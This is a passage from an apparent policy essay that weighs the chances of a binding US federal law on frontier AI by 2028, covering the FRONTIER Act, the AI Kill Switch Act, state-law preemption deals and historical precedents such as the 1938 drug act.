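The FRONTIER Act is milder and has sponsors from both parties. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed verifier, which must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable 90 days on a full finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, so the burden of proof would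 stay with the government.

Officials could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. If they cannot lower it, that may be a mistake, because better training methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. Anthropic trained Claude 3.7, a leading model of early 2025, with slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar emergency power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, would let federal officials restrict a model because of imminent catastrophe only through an order from the Commerce Secretary. Congress therefore can't sensibly pass both bills unchanged.

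More proposals are coming. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for leadership of the Senate Democrats, wants mandatory independent evaluations and liability for developers (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*, 2026). Three House members from both parties released an outline for another safety bill on 19 November (Office of Rep. Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

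Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin proposes a joint committee like the one Congress created for atomic energy in 1946. The atomic energy committee gave Congress expertise, but it also helped keep critics out of nuclear policy. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) express a related worry about Schumer, who conducted much of the Senate's AI work in private in 2023.

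### If a serious accident happens while a bill is ready

The older example is the 1938 drug act, which followed the Elixir deaths. To lead to a similar law, an AI accident would probably have to be sudden, hurt people whom the public can identify, and be traceable to a particular model. A power cut whose cause engineers disputed for a year would create much less pressure for new rules. Existing law would also have to look inadequate, as it did after the Elixir deaths but not after FTX.

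The first signs would be hearings within weeks, floor time for a bill stalled in committee, and large developers dropping their objections to it. If Congress moved as fast as it did on drug regulation, it would pass a law within a year.

A law passed after a first AI accident would not necessarily require approval before release. After a disaster, Congress tends to pass whichever bill is most developed. At the moment that is probably the FRONTIER Act, so the most likely result is audits and emergency orders. Congress also stopped short of requiring approval in 1938. Supporters of required approval would need a bill like Khanna's to be much further along by the time of the accident.

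### If the president keeps deciding without a statute

This is the situation now. The earlier case is the SEC's regulation of cryptocurrency through lawsuits from 2017 to 2025. That policy ended when a new president took office, and the next inauguration is in January 2029.

Executive discretion can last as long as Congress is deadlocked, companies comply and no court rules against it. President Trump has little reason to give it up. He told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he could veto a bill that limited his freedom to act. The FRONTIER Act would limit it by largely preventing officials from using export law as they did against Anthropic in June. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to go further and require disclosure and court review of any restriction on a model, possibly with a congressional override.

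Signs of this path would include another private letter to a developer, more releases limited to government-cleared customers, and a review framework that is still secret at the end of 2027. For the leading closed models, the resulting restrictions could be as strict as step 4 without any law requiring them, and they could also end suddenly.

### If industry trades light federal rules for an end to state laws

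Food companies made a similar bargain in 2016. Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food took effect on 1 July, and by the end of the month Congress had replaced it with a weaker national requirement. Companies that had fought labels for years supported the federal version to avoid different rules in each state.

AI developers have the same motive, since New York's and Illinois's frontier laws take effect in January 2027. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act promise a uniform standard instead of a "patchwork of state regulations" (Rep. Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). An earlier draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The July version would override a narrower set of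 state laws, those on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks, and would leave state laws that protect children in place.

But the July version has no end date, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects to that. It also objects that developers would still decide for themselves whether a risky model's benefits justified releasing it. In September it joined a coalition asking Congress to set binding standards that states could exceed (ARI, 2026). Some conservatives dislike the bargain too. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called overriding state law a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Two Democratic senators have introduced the GUARDRAILS Act, which would cancel Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws (Sen. Murphy's office, *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse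 Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*).

A deal probably needs support from both parties, and Democrats can now demand more for their support than they could in July. A deal would look close if the sponsors added an end date, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the same text, or party leaders attached it to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. This seems the most likely way to get a federal AI statute if there is no accident, but the least likely to produce a statute at step 3 or above.

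### What people have forecast

No prominent published forecast appears to give both a date and a probability for a binding federal law on frontier AI. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described Congress as unlikely to act before the midterms, and it did not. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the elections could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Newsweek quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicting an "intense time for AI legislation" over the next few months, and the outgoing Republican congressman Thomas Massie doubting that Congress will ever "bite the hand that feeds it".

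The chance of a federal AI law that reaches step 3 by the end of 2028 might be roughly 16 per cent, or about one in six. This assumes a 40 per cent chance of a serious, traceable AI accident by then, a 50 per cent chance that the accident leads to a federal law in the same period, and a 50 per cent chance that this law reaches step 3. Together these give 10 per cent. The other 6 points come from the 60 per cent chance of no accident, assuming a 10 per cent chance of a step 3 law in that case. All of these inputs are guesses, and a much higher chance of an accident would raise the total. A milder federal law at step 2 seems about as likely as not over the same period.

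### Whether AI moves too fast for history to help

Lags measured in decades may mean little for a technology that changes every few months. The EU and China acted much sooner after ChatGPT than after Facebook or bitcoin. Congress has also sped up, at least in drafting. The essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act went from draft to bill in seven weeks.

Introducing a bill takes only a willing sponsor, though, and two months later this one was still in committee (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). Legislatures could also act quickly long before computers existed. Congress passed the steamboat law of 1852 33 days after a fire on the *Henry Clay* killed at least 70 people on the Hudson. Assembling a majority is usually the slow part, and faster models don't obviously make it easier.

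The speed argument is more convincing for the period before a shock. When a technology reaches half of adults in under four years, early accidents are more likely, so the lag between first sale and regulation should shrink even if the wait after an accident does not. A delay also matters more when the technology changes quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI announced or released at least four models between April and July 2026, so a law that took as long as the 1938 drug act would arrive several models late. Congress could leave the details to an agency that can update them, though the vague steamboat law of 1838 shows the risk of leaving too much open.

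The older cases would prove a poor guide to AI if, by the end of 2028, Congress passed a law requiring approval for new frontier models without a serious accident and against the united opposition of the largest developers. The same would be true if a law took widely used chatbots away from adults. If an AI accident killed 100 people, with a clear cause and bills already in Congress, but no binding federal law followed within 32 months, the time Congress took after FTX collapsed, that would count heavily against the idea that a prepared bill and a disaster are usually enough to produce a law.
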